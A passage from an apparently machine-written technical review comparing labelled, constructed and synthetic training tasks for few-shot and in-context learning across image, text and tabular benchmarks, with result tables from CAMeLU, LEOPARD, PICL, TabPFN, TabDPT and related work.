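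CAMeLU's tasks need no labels, but its main backbone had learned to classify the same ImageNet categories from human labels. Vettoruzzo and colleagues also ran it with two backbones trained without labels, by the self-supervised methods SimCLR and SwAV. In a separate test, they fitted a linear classifier to the same two kinds of backbone for each task. The results on birds were:

| Backbone | CAMeLU, 1 shot | Linear classifier, 1 shot | CAMeLU, 5 shots | Linear classifier, 5 shots |
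|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet | 65.5% | Not tested | 80.4% | Not tested |
| SwAV | 44.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| SimCLR | 36.9% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 66.9% |

When its backbone is trained without labels, CAMeLU scores 10 to 18 points lower at one shot than CAML did with a backbone trained with labels. On birds, aircraft and Meta-iNat, it also does worse than a linear classifier on the same features. CAMeLU's results therefore don't support the claim that learning entirely without labels beats learning with them.

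Good labelled features may not need the transformer either. The 18-layer ImageNet network of Oh and colleagues reached 83.9% on 5-way 5-shot bird tasks with only a linear classifier. CAMeLU reached 80.4% and CAML 66.8%, both with a larger backbone. The test tasks differed, because Oh and colleagues drew from all the bird species and Vettoruzzo and colleagues from a test split. But the gap to CAML is so wide that CAML's meta-training probably made the features less useful for birds, in which case CAMeLU beat CAML largely because its training tasks harmed the features less.

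CAMeLU and CAML had the same frozen backbone, transformer and photographs, so the 10.9-point difference on birds must come from the training tasks. This rules out the strongest version of the features position, that the choice of tasks makes no difference once the backbone is good.

The backbone had already learned to separate the categories in CAML's tasks, so those tasks were probably too easy to teach the transformer much. In a smaller run on miniImageNet, CAML's validation accuracy hardly changed during training, while CAMeLU's rose. The result therefore does not show that labelled tasks are worse in general. With a self-supervised backbone, the labelled tasks would be harder and provide information that the features lack. Running CAML on the SimCLR and SwAV backbones would test this, but Vettoruzzo and colleagues report no such run.

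Vettoruzzo and colleagues also gave CAML a smaller transformer and a weaker backbone than the original, to make the comparison fair and to fit their hardware, and they note that this lowered its scores. Labelled tasks from more varied sources helped CAML a little. Adding a dataset of everyday scenes and one of fungi raised its one-shot accuracy on birds from 54.6% to 56.9% and left CAMeLU's unchanged.

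The lead on birds also depends on the number of queries per training task, which is 25 in the main results. With a single query per task and one support example per class, CAMeLU scored 54.8% on birds, level with CAML. Its score on Meta-iNat fell by only 1.5 points, to 55.8%, so its advantage there looks more robust.

### Large pretrained backbones

CAMeLU scored highest on unfamiliar targets with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their accompanying text. The table shows one-shot accuracy with training tasks from ImageNet alone and from the wider mixture that includes everyday scenes and fungi.

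| Target | ImageNet backbone, ImageNet tasks | CLIP, ImageNet tasks | CLIP, wider mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-fs | 61.8% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| CUB birds | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| Aircraft | 33.2% | 37.8% | 49.2% |
| Meta-iNat | 57.3% | 61.2% | 68.0% |

With CLIP as the backbone, drawing tasks from more varied images raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points on these targets, although the same change had barely helped with the ImageNet backbone. This may be because CLIP's features contain distinctions that ImageNet training discards, and the transformer needs varied tasks to learn to use them. Kirsch and colleagues found a similar combination effective when they applied random transformations to pretrained features.

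But a backbone like CLIP makes the 2018 conjecture harder to test. The conjecture compares tasks built with and without human annotation, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, brings a great deal of human description into both. It is also unclear which test sets are far from the training data. OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training images, so Vettoruzzo and colleagues could not check whether they overlap with the test sets. Photographs of birds and aircraft with their names in the caption are common on the web, so CLIP may already have learned to tell these classes apart.

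Labelled tasks also benefit from such backbones. The original version of CAML used CLIP, and without fine-tuning it matched or beat the best meta-learner on 8 of 11 benchmarks, even though many competitors had trained on the target's own domain. It did worse than them on chest X-rays, so a very large backbone did not remove every mismatch.

Models that process text as well as images can also use class names. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests such models on seven datasets, including skin diseases, crop pests and satellite scenes, with prompts such as "a centered satellite photo of [class]". A name can resolve an ambiguity in a small support set. In the red-circle task, a learner given the name "red" for class A needs no prior from training tasks to choose between colour and shape. This works only if the model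 has already learned to match the name to images of the class, which is less likely for a rare disease than for a river.

*Revisiting Continuity of Image Tokens for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2025) and *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) still use the four datasets of Guo and colleagues. These datasets would be most informative about the conjecture if researchers took the older approach of training a backbone from scratch on a small, known set of photographs, because they could then say which distinctions the labels rewarded.

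## Text classification with labelled, constructed and mixed tasks

The text experiments include a learner that trains on labelled and constructed tasks together, which the image experiments lack. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Natural Language Classification Tasks* (Bansal, Jha and colleagues, 2020) compares this learner with similar ones that trained on only one kind of task. All the learners started from BERT, a transformer with 110 million weights that had already learned to fill in missing words in unlabelled text.

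### Tasks from hidden words

The constructed tasks also use missing words, but the learner never has to name them. To build an N-way task, a program

1. picks N words at random,
2. collects several sentences that contain each word,
3. replaces the word with a blank in all of its sentences, and
4. numbers the N groups of sentences in random order and splits each group into support examples and queries.

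The learner then has to work out which support sentences have the same missing word as the query.

In one 2-way task, the hidden words are "Democratic" and "capital". The support set has two sentences about an American political party, labelled 1, and two about Honolulu and Washington, labelled 2. The query describes New Delhi as the ____ of India. The answer is 2, because "capital" completes both the query and the sentences about Honolulu and Washington. In another task, "capital" could have label 1 and be paired with an unrelated word.

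A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 50 million pairs and more than 400 trillion sets of four. Bansal and colleagues generated about two million tasks with two to four words each. The sentences came from Wikipedia, which was already part of BERT's training text, so any benefit comes from the tasks and not from new kinds of text.

The designer assumes that whatever helps predict a missing word will also help with the target task. This is plausible for topics and grammar, but less so for opinions. A task with "excellent" and "terrible" as the hidden words would require the learner to judge sentiment, but two random words rarely differ in sentiment.

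### Eight labelled tasks, two million constructed ones, or both

The learner that trained only on labelled tasks is LEOPARD, from Bansal, Jha and McCallum (2019), in *Learning to Few-Shot Learn Across Diverse Natural Language Classification Tasks*. It extends MAML to tasks with different numbers of classes. To do this, it computes the starting output weights for each class n from that class's support examples:

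wₙ = average of g(f(x)) over the support examples x of class n,

where f is BERT and g is a small network. It then takes several gradient steps on the support set. Each layer has its own step size, which meta-training also learns.

LEOPARD's training tasks came from eight labelled datasets. Five are for versions of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and one is for classifying phrases as positive or negative. A second learner trained only on hidden-word tasks, and a third trained on hidden-word tasks half of the time and labelled tasks otherwise.

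The table shows average accuracy on 12 new tasks, each with 2 to 13 classes. The tasks include sorting names into types, classifying political messages and predicting product star ratings.

| Examples per class | No meta-training | Constructed tasks | Labelled tasks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.1% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 51.6% | 55.5% | 58.4% |
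| 32 | 55.3% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 60.8% |

The mixture did best throughout. Bansal and colleagues attribute its lead over LEOPARD to the constructed tasks, but two other differences may have contributed. LEOPARD trained for less time and adapted all of BERT's layers to each task, while the other two learners kept about half of BERT's weights fixed. Neither difference affects the comparison between the mixture and constructed tasks alone, where adding labelled tasks raised accuracy by 7.8 points with four examples per class and 4.6 points with 32.

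The lead of labelled tasks over constructed ones comes mostly from targets that involve opinions. Five of the 12 tasks are of this kind: star ratings for four types of product, and tweets about airlines. With four examples per class, labelled tasks were ahead by 9 to 20 points on ratings of electronics, kitchen goods and books. Averaging the published scores for the other seven tasks gives a different picture:

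| Examples per class | No meta-training | Constructed tasks | Labelled tasks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.0% | 42.4% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 40.9% | 49.6% | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| 16 | 51.7% | 54.7% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 58.6% | 53.9% | 58.6% |

Here constructed tasks tie with labelled ones at four examples and lead by 4.6 points at 32. With 32 examples, LEOPARD does worse than BERT does without meta-training. The lead of constructed tasks grows with more examples, as it does with CAMeLU, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues expected.

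### Disaster tweets and book reviews

Two target tasks show how much the result can depend on the labelled training tasks. One is deciding whether a tweet refers to a disaster, and the other is deciding whether a book review is positive or negative. The book review task is not among the 12 new tasks because the labelled training tasks include a similar one. Chance accuracy is 50% for both. Each figure is an average over ten random support sets, followed by the standard deviation.

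| Target, examples per class | No meta-training | Constructed tasks | Labelled tasks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster tweets, 4 | 55.7 ± 10.3 | 62.3 ± 9.2 | 51.5 ± 4.3 | 55.3 ± 8.3 |
| Disaster tweets, 16 | 64.5 ± 8.9 | 72.9 ± 1.7 | 61.3 ± 2.8 | 70.6 ± 2.2 |
| Book reviews, 4 | 54.8 ± 3.8 | 55.7 ± 2.6 | 82.5 ± 1.3 | 84.7 ± 0.4 |
| Book reviews, 16 | 65.6 ± 4.1 | 62.9 ± 4.4 | 83.3 ± 0.8 | 85.1 ± 0.7 |

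With four examples per class, constructed tasks beat labelled ones by about 11 points on disaster tweets but lose by 27 on book reviews. The lead on disaster tweets is about as large as the variation between support sets. If the two scores vary independently and follow normal distributions, a designer with a single support set would see labelled tasks ahead on disaster tweets about one time in seven. With 16 examples per class, this would almost never happen.

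Alignment may explain this result. Practice with inference and sentiment has little to do with recognising a disaster, while hidden-word tasks give practice in recognising what a sentence is about. Bansal and colleagues had already suspected in their 2019 paper that the labelled tasks did harm here, because plain BERT did better. But nobody measured the alignment of these tasks, so this explanation is based only on their content.

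The book reviews come from Amazon, and LEOPARD's validation data included labelled Amazon reviews of music, toys and videos, which gave it some information about the target. This probably explains only a small part of its lead on book reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier that trained on the same labelled tasks without those reviews, and kept its output layer for sentiment, reached 74.8% with four examples per class.

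A mismatch in format can also make constructed tasks harmful. In judging whether one sentence about science follows from another, the learner trained on hidden-word tasks scored 50.7% with four examples per class. BERT without meta-training scored 58.5%, LEOPARD 69.5% and the mixture 76.8%. Hidden-word tasks contain only single sentences, so they give no practice in comparing two.

Mixing labelled and constructed tasks looks like the safest of the three options when the designer does not know the target task. With four examples per class, the mixture scored 7 points lower than constructed tasks alone on disaster tweets but 29 points higher on book reviews, and it beat labelled tasks alone on both.

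### When a learner can ignore the support set

The mixture's advantage over LEOPARD on book reviews and science sentences is harder to explain, since the labelled tasks already suited those targets. Bansal and colleagues attribute it to meta-overfitting in LEOPARD. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of overfitting: if one fixed rule solves every training task, a learner can apply that rule and ignore the support set.

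Suppose every training task labels squares A and circles B. A network can learn to label every query by its shape without using the other examples. Training then doesn't teach it to infer the labelling rule from examples, which it would need to do for a new task that labels red objects A and blue objects B.

Yin and colleagues produced this failure with handwritten characters from Omniglot. In their 20-way 1-shot tasks, each character kept the same label in every task. MAML labelled 99.2% of the training queries correctly before adapting to the support set. On tasks with new characters, its accuracy was only 7.8% after adapting, compared with 5% by chance.

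Their remedy is to limit how much the network can memorise. They add random noise to the weights that do not adapt to each task, and minimise

query error + β·D,

where D measures how far the distribution of these noisy weights is from a standard normal distribution. Memorising a label for every character requires precise weights, which makes D large, so it becomes cheaper for the learner to get the labels from the support set. With this penalty, accuracy before adaptation fell to 5.0% on the training tasks, and accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%. The size of β matters, because a very strong penalty also prevents the network from storing what it needs.

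A network can have this problem and still have a low training error. Yin and colleagues also trained networks to predict how far a pictured object had turned from its standard position. Networks that memorised the standard positions of the 50 training objects had a lower training error than those that learned to use the support set.

Reshuffling the labels in each task prevents this kind of memorisation, but not every problem allows it. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medicines, where each patient is a task and the patient's medical history is the support set. Swapping the medicines at random would destroy the link between symptoms and treatment. Without reshuffling, the system could memorise the patients it trained on and then ignore a new patient's history.

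LEOPARD computes its output weights from the support set, so its predictions always depend on that set to some extent. But with only eight labelled datasets to train on, the gradient steps can become unnecessary. The learned step sizes shrank towards zero in many of LEOPARD's layers during meta-training, which suggests that this happened. In the learner trained on the mixture, the step sizes stayed well above zero in most layers, even though it trained for much longer.

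In hidden-word tasks, the word is missing, its label is random, and each task appears only once in training, so the learner has to use the support set instead of memorising. The step sizes are only indirect evidence that this explains the mixture's advantage, because the two learners also differ in which layers they adapt.

### Harder and more varied constructed tasks

Bansal, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2021) found in *Diverse Distributions of Self-Supervised Tasks for Meta-Learning in NLP* that choosing the hidden words at random often makes the tasks too easy. They grouped words with related meanings into clusters, then tested a learner that had trained on random words. On 4-way tasks, its accuracy was 96.5% when the hidden words came from different clusters and 78.4% when they came from the same one. Labelled image tasks with random ImageNet categories seem to have a similar weakness.

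They therefore compared several ways of choosing the tasks. The table shows average accuracy on three groups of targets with eight examples per class.

| Source of training tasks | Review sentiment | Types of name | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 59.1% | 61.4% | 44.8% |
| Common words more often | 60.2% | 64.0% | 44.4% |
| Words from one cluster | 62.2% | 64.5% | 45.0% |
| Clusters updated during training | 63.6% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
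| Words from one cluster, web text | 64.7% | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Clusters of whole sentences | 61.1% | 51.7% | 43.5% |

In the fourth row, the program regularly regroups the words by how similar their sentences are, as measured by the current learner, and draws more and more tasks from these groups. This keeps the tasks difficult as the learner improves. The best new method raised average accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with choosing words at random. Replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of web text also helped, especially on tasks about types of name.

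The last row shows a method like CACTUs, where the classes are clusters of sentences and no words are hidden. These tasks were easy to learn, but the learner gained little from them. It reached 98.9% on new tasks of the same kind but only 45% to 71% on 4-way hidden-word tasks.

Improving the constructed tasks did not make up for the lack of training on sentiment. On the four sets of product reviews, LEOPARD averaged 82.5% with eight examples per class, 19 points more than the learner with updated clusters. With 32 examples per class, the gap narrowed to 6 points.

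Constructed tasks did better on FewRel 2.0, a benchmark for recognising how two things named in a sentence are related. Its labelled training tasks come from Wikipedia and its test tasks from biomedical papers. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, learners trained on constructed tasks scored 78.8% with Wikipedia text and 80.4% with web text, compared with 78.6% for the best labelled method tested. On 1-shot tasks, the labelled method beat the web-text learner, 67.4% to 61.3%, perhaps because the constructed training tasks always had more than one example per class.

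Combining the two sources worked well here too. Further training on the benchmark's labelled tasks raised the web-text learner to 84.3% on 5-way 5-shot tasks and 67.7% on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

### Pretraining text as a source of tasks

These results are now mainly of historical interest. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the learners above had to change their weights for each new task. A current language model can take a few examples, an instruction or both in its input, without anyone first designing a set of few-shot tasks.

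The text a language model trains on already contains tasks. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that training on any sequences in which earlier parts help to predict later ones produces some form of in-context learning. In a list of countries and their capitals, for example, the first few lines show what should follow the next country. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) traces the ability to repeated patterns of this kind. *In-context Pretraining* (2023) reports better in-context learning when related documents follow one another during training.

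Such tasks do not fit neatly into either category. No annotator prepared them, but the pretraining data contains human judgements, because web pages show reviews next to star ratings and questions next to answers. The same is true of image backbones trained on captions.

Pretraining also changes how a model uses the support examples. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones barely lowered accuracy. This suggests that the examples often help a model recognise a task it already knows rather than learn a new one. Extra meta-training may add little on tasks the model already knows.

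*Pre-Training to Learn in Context* (Gu, Dong et al., 2023) directly compares constructed and labelled tasks for in-context learning. Its method, PICL, searches for paragraphs of ordinary text that involve the same implicit task, such as expressing an opinion. For each of 80 million paragraphs, it finds the 20 most similar ones and joins as many as fit into a single training sequence. The model learns to predict every word in the sequence. The labelled alternative, MetaICL, trains on sequences of examples from human-annotated datasets.

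Both methods started from the same version of GPT-2, with 770 million weights. Over seven classification tasks with four examples in the input, PICL averaged 64.4%, MetaICL 60.0%, and the original model 55.2%. Further training on ordinary documents raised the original model's average to 57.2%, so more text alone explains only part of PICL's gain. MetaICL did better on one inference task, probably because some of its training tasks used the same answers, "yes" and "no".

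However, PICL does depend on labels, because the network that detects whether two paragraphs involve the same task was trained on the same 37 annotated datasets that MetaICL used. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same labels. An earlier method, which automatically generated four kinds of task without help from labels, averaged 51.4%, less than the original model. Gu and colleagues suspect that this method's classification tasks biased the model's output because their only answers were "true" and "false".

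The random labels that prevent memorisation in constructed tasks can also be used in labelled ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes *symbol tuning*, which trains a language model on labelled examples but replaces labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols. The model then has to work out from the examples what each symbol means.

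More recent comparisons of human and machine-made training data concern instructions, where the model receives a description of the task instead of a support set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on *Unnatural Instructions*, a somewhat noisy dataset of machine-generated instructions, gives results comparable to training on high-quality data curated by people. This is encouraging for constructed tasks but does not settle the question for few-shot learning. Such datasets also still have human-written data at their core.

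*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts hidden-word tasks to in-context learning. The model sees several sentences with the same missing word and is trained to write another. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B from 78% to 87% in a 4-way test with new words. The test closely matched the training tasks, and the paper has no comparison with labelled tasks.

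The training changed only Llama-3's representations of two special symbols, one for the missing word and one that separates the sentences. All the other weights stayed fixed, so the model must already have had most of the ability to learn a word from context. The method also worked without large-scale pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on 5.8 million words and punctuation marks of speech to children reached 72% on new words from that source, compared with 71% for the original Llama-3.

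## Prediction on tables with synthetic tasks and tasks from real data

A hospital's table might have columns for age, weight and blood sugar, while a bank's might have columns for income, debt and postcode. The number and scale of the columns also vary, and the answer may be a diagnosis in one table and a house price in another. This variety makes tables a useful test of training tasks built without knowledge of the target. All photographs consist of pixels, so one labelled collection such as ImageNet can supply training tasks for many uses. Tables have no such collection, and no single set of human labels can define the target tasks, so a designer has to generate artificial tables or collect real ones about other subjects.

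The results of the main models in this section are also easier to interpret than many image and text results, because no backbone trained on human labels contributed to them. These models started from random weights or from a model trained only on artificial tables.

### A table from a random graph

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, trained a transformer entirely on artificial tables, then used it on real ones without changing its weights. About half of the artificial tables come from random neural networks. The other half come from random *causal graphs*, in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise. To make one task from a causal graph, the program

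1. draws a random network of variables in layers, gives each connection a random weight, and deletes some connections,
2. picks some variables as columns and another as the answer, and leaves the rest hidden,
3. computes every variable for each row as z = a(weighted sum of its causes + noise), with new noise for each row and the same function a, such as tanh, for the whole table,
4. cuts the range of the answer at random points to make up to ten classes, and shuffles their labels, and
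5. splits the 1,024 rows at random into a support set and a query set.

The transformer then predicts the hidden answers in the query set from the complete rows in the support set.

For example, let u be a random number, v = tanh(2u + noise) and w = tanh(v − u + noise). If u is 0.5 and the two noise values are −0.2 and 0.1, then v is 0.66 and w is 0.26. Suppose the program picks v and w as the columns and labels a row A whenever u is above 0.3, so this row is (0.66, 0.26) with label A. Here the label comes from a cause of the columns, but in another table it could come from an effect. The transformer never receives the graph or the formulas, so it has to infer from the other rows how the label relates to the columns.

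The artificial tables act as a prior, as in the argument for matching. Hollmann and colleagues trained their model on about 9.2 million tables, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. A later version used about 130 million.

### What the generator assumes

Training uses no real tables, but the generator reflects many assumptions about them. It uses simple graphs more often than complicated ones. In its tables, some columns matter much more than others, neighbouring columns are often correlated, some columns contain categories instead of quantities, and classes differ in size.

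Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings partly by looking at 150 real tables from OpenML, a public repository. They considered features such as class sizes and the strength of correlations, and used the same tables to check whether their methods worked. The 30 test tables also came from OpenML, with the same limits on size. The researchers removed the test tables from the 150 and looked for copies by comparing the numbers of rows, columns and classes. They therefore didn't need to see the test tables to design the generator, but they knew a lot about the population those tables came from.

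TabPFN did best where these assumptions held. On 18 test tables with only numerical columns and no missing values, it had an average rank of 2.9 among eight methods. AutoGluon, a system that spends up to an hour combining many models, averaged 4.0. Across all 30 test tables, including 12 with categories or missing values, TabPFN averaged 3.7 and AutoGluon 3.8. TabPFN's worst result relative to other methods was on a table with many irrelevant columns, a case its designers had not focused on. It classified that table perfectly when given only the five most important columns. Artificial tasks can therefore be a poor match for a target, as labelled ones can.

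In a smaller experiment, Hollmann and colleagues also changed only the generator. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training on causal graphs gave an average AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.865 for random neural networks.

### Hiding a column of a real table

A real table usually has one designated target column, but any column can be used as the target. *STUNT* (Nam, Tack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table about diabetes, where predicting blood sugar from age and body mass index is useful training for predicting diabetes from the same columns. People chose which columns to record, but the new task needs no additional labelling.

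STUNT is a few-shot method that trains on the unlabelled rows of the target table. For each task, it picks a random set of columns, clusters the rows on those columns with k-means, and uses the clusters as classes. It then replaces the values in the chosen columns with random values from the same columns, so that the learner cannot get the class directly from them. It trains a prototypical network on these tasks. The table shows average accuracy on eight real tabular datasets, and its second column gives the accuracy of a nearest-mean rule on the original data.

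| Examples per class | No training tasks | UMTRA | CACTUs | STUNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 41.9% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 69.4% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 74.1% | Not tested | 75.0% | 76.4% |

UMTRA needs ways to alter an example without changing its class, and Nam and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of good ones for tables. STUNT's lead over the nearest-mean rule shrinks from 11 points to 2 as the number of examples grows. Hsu and colleagues would expect this, but the experiment has no labelled training tasks, so it doesn't test their conjecture.

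A network trained on one set of constructed tasks can also predict several targets. In a table of audio clips, each clip has six yes-or-no labels for moods such as "quiet" or "sad". A single STUNT network averaged 60.5% across the six labels with one example per class, compared with 57.6% for CACTUs.

*TabDPT* (Ma, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on 123 real tables with 32 million rows in total, then uses it on new tables. At each training step, the program picks a random column to predict, shuffles the others and drops some of them. A table with k columns gives k·2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations of a column to predict and a set of other columns, or about 5,000 for 10 columns and 10 million for 20.

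Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of model on tasks from three sources and tracked its test error. When the model trained only on the original answer columns of real tables, it began to overfit after about 50 epochs (fixed-length stretches of training). When it trained on randomly chosen answer columns from the same tables, it kept improving for about 500 epochs. Training on artificial tables from the 2022 TabPFN generator gave a higher error throughout than training on the randomly chosen columns.

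In this direct comparison, constructed tasks clearly worked better than labelled ones. However, the original answer columns provide only about one task per table, so the labelled tasks may have done worse because there were too few of them rather than because they were misaligned. The comparison with artificial tables covers only one early generator.

The finished TabDPT and the second version of TabPFN had almost the same average AUC on 72 classification tables, 0.933 and 0.932. The models differ in design, training data and compute, so we can't tell from these scores which training tasks are better.

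### Training on a single table

In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) test how little variety in training data a model needs to generalise. They trained 88 models of the same design, each on one real table, and tested all of them on 107 other tables. A model trained only on a table about colleges performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees and trains on each target table separately.

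The number of columns mattered far more than the number of rows. Removing about 70% of the columns from the colleges table left the model no better than a linear one, but removing the same share of the rows did little harm. When the researchers kept the tables unchanged and varied only the number of tasks, the models were barely better than chance with five tasks and did well with tens of thousands. This supports the explanation that TabDPT's labelled tasks did worse because there were too few of them.

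Models trained on a table with the same subject as the target did no better than models trained on other tables, and a table that was good preparation for one target was usually good for the rest. This counts against the matching position, at least if similarity means having the same subject.

Shaheen and colleagues also question whether training tasks act as a prior here, since a prior learned from one table about colleges should give California house prices no probability. They argue that the model instead learns to find similar rows in the support set and combine their answers. To test this, they reused the support rows as queries. Models that returned the known answers more accurately also predicted new ones more accurately, with a correlation of 0.89. Forcing the model to compare rows by distance raised AUC by 0.11 on average for three poor training tables and made almost no difference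 for three good ones.

Like the transformers trained on wide caps of a sphere, these models had many examples to work with. The test tables have hundreds or thousands of labelled rows, so some are usually similar to the row being predicted. With only one example per class, there may be no similar example.

Variety also helped when Shaheen and colleagues trained on 1,732 real tables. Keeping only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns lowered R², the share of variation that predictions explain, from 0.815 to 0.789 on new regression tables. Tables with few columns are poor training data alone, but they add kinds of task that the wider tables lack. Removing tables with very few columns, along with nearly duplicate columns, raised R² to 0.828.

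### Real tables after synthetic ones

A designer can also use both sources. Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, took the second version of TabPFN and trained it further on 71 real tables with their original answer columns. They used a very low learning rate and added a penalty to the loss,

(α/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the list of the model's weights before the extra training. This discourages the model from losing what it learned from artificial tables.

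Training on real tables from both OpenML and Kaggle, a data-science competition site, raised the average normalised AUC on 29 test tables from 0.954 to 0.976. On this scale, the worst method on each table scores 0 and the best scores 1. The gain was 0.019 with OpenML alone and 0.015 with Kaggle alone. Training on about 97,000 small tables from the web made the model worse, so more real tables are not enough if each one gives the model little to learn from.

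Overlap between training and test tables is a serious risk because public repositories often contain several copies of the same table. The researchers used only training tables with more than 10,000 rows, and all the test tables were smaller. They also compared names, shapes and column names, searched for identical rows and columns, and checked by hand for shared sources. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

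Some of the improvement may come from using larger tables rather than real ones. The original model trained on artificial tables with up to 2,048 rows, while the further training used real tables with up to 20,000. Larger training tables gave larger gains, and the experiment did not test equally large artificial tables.

### Changing only the generator

*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) kept a small model and its training budget fixed and changed only the generator of the artificial training tables. Each version trained on 40,000 of them. The table shows average AUC on two sets of real classification tables. "Realism" means adding missing values, extreme values, wrong labels and similar flaws.

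| Generator | TabArena, 21 tables | OpenML-CC18, 31 tables |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| One kind of function per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| The same, with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Also tables that mix several kinds | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Mixed kinds, with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |

Adding either variety or realism to the simpler generator raises AUC. But once the generator mixes several kinds of function within a table, adding realism no longer raises AUC, and lowers it by 0.03 on the second set. Bouadi and colleagues suggest that 40,000 tables are too few to learn from so much variation, and expect the combination to do best with more training. The number of training tables clearly matters, because training on tables from the 2022 generator gives results close to chance here, while TabPFN did well after training on 230 times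 as many tables from the same generator.

They also measured how closely artificial tables resemble four real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, their complete generator scored only 0.006 to 0.014 higher than TabICLv2's, yet it led by 0.03 and 0.10 in AUC on the two sets of test tables. This resemblance therefore doesn't explain much of the difference in AUC.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger model trained only on artificial tables, made by a generator that uses eight kinds of function and many kinds of graph. When the researchers replaced this generator with the previous version's, performance fell more than after any other change they tested, and the new model did worse than the previous one. But the previous model gained nothing from the new generator, so a generator's benefit also depends on whether the model can use the extra variety.

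*Mitra* (2025) also varies its training tasks, by mixing causal graphs with several kinds of decision-tree model. It reports that training on the mixture leads to better predictions from fewer examples.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *TabAbax* that improving only the generator added 228 Elo points on regression tables. *Elo* is a rating based on pairwise comparisons, and a 228-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of them.

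Benchmark standings change quickly. When TabICLv2 came out in early 2026, it beat RealTabPFN-2.5, a tuned model that had trained further on real tables, on two large benchmarks, but RealTabPFN-2.5 was ahead with only 16 labelled rows. By the end of October, TabAbax was 115 Elo points ahead of TabICLv2 on the 51 tables of TabArena, but ranked only 11th of 99 methods. *TabGift* (2026) lists other new models, including TabFM, EXAONE and LimiX, and *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to Mitra. Because these models differ in design and compute as well as training tasks, the rankings cannot isolate the effect of the tasks.

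### Breadth or tuning?

A generator built without the target tables could succeed because its tasks are varied enough to prepare a model for almost any table, or because its designers adjusted it until it suited public benchmarks. The second would be another example of matching, with the designers' experience in place of labelled tasks. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) raises the concern that TabPFN may be overfit to the peculiarities of small public tables. Checking the training data for benchmark rows cannot detect this kind of leak.

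There is good evidence of tuning in the first TabPFN. Its designers consulted 150 real tables, and its weaknesses reflected their choices. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024) notes how much the designers emphasised realistic data. Researchers also tend to build on generators that have done well on public tables, so later designs can inherit earlier tuning.

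TabICLv2 is better evidence for breadth. Qu and colleagues aimed for variety and developed its generator "mostly without experimental feedback", partly to avoid overfitting to the validation tables. Two details of the generator did not work as intended because of programming mistakes. But the generator keeps TabPFN's causal graphs and borrows from other earlier generators. Qu and colleagues also made categorical columns in the same table more likely to have the same number of categories, because they had seen this in real data.

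The success of training on a single table also favours breadth, since a table about colleges was not tuned for predicting house prices. But the tasks cannot be completely arbitrary. Qu and colleagues discard about 35% of their artificial classification tables in the main stage of training, mostly because a simple tree-based model cannot predict the answers better than a constant guess. In the CACTUs experiments, random groups of images made useless training tasks. The designers of a generator seem to need general knowledge, such as that columns depend on one another in ways a model can learn, more than details of particular benchmarks.

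A stricter test would use private tables of a kind that public repositories lack. Two teams would each design a task generator, but only one team would have access to similar tables. Both would then train the same model on the same number of tasks. If the two trained models performed equally well, breadth would be the better explanation. The test should include very small support sets, where a wrong prior does the most harm.
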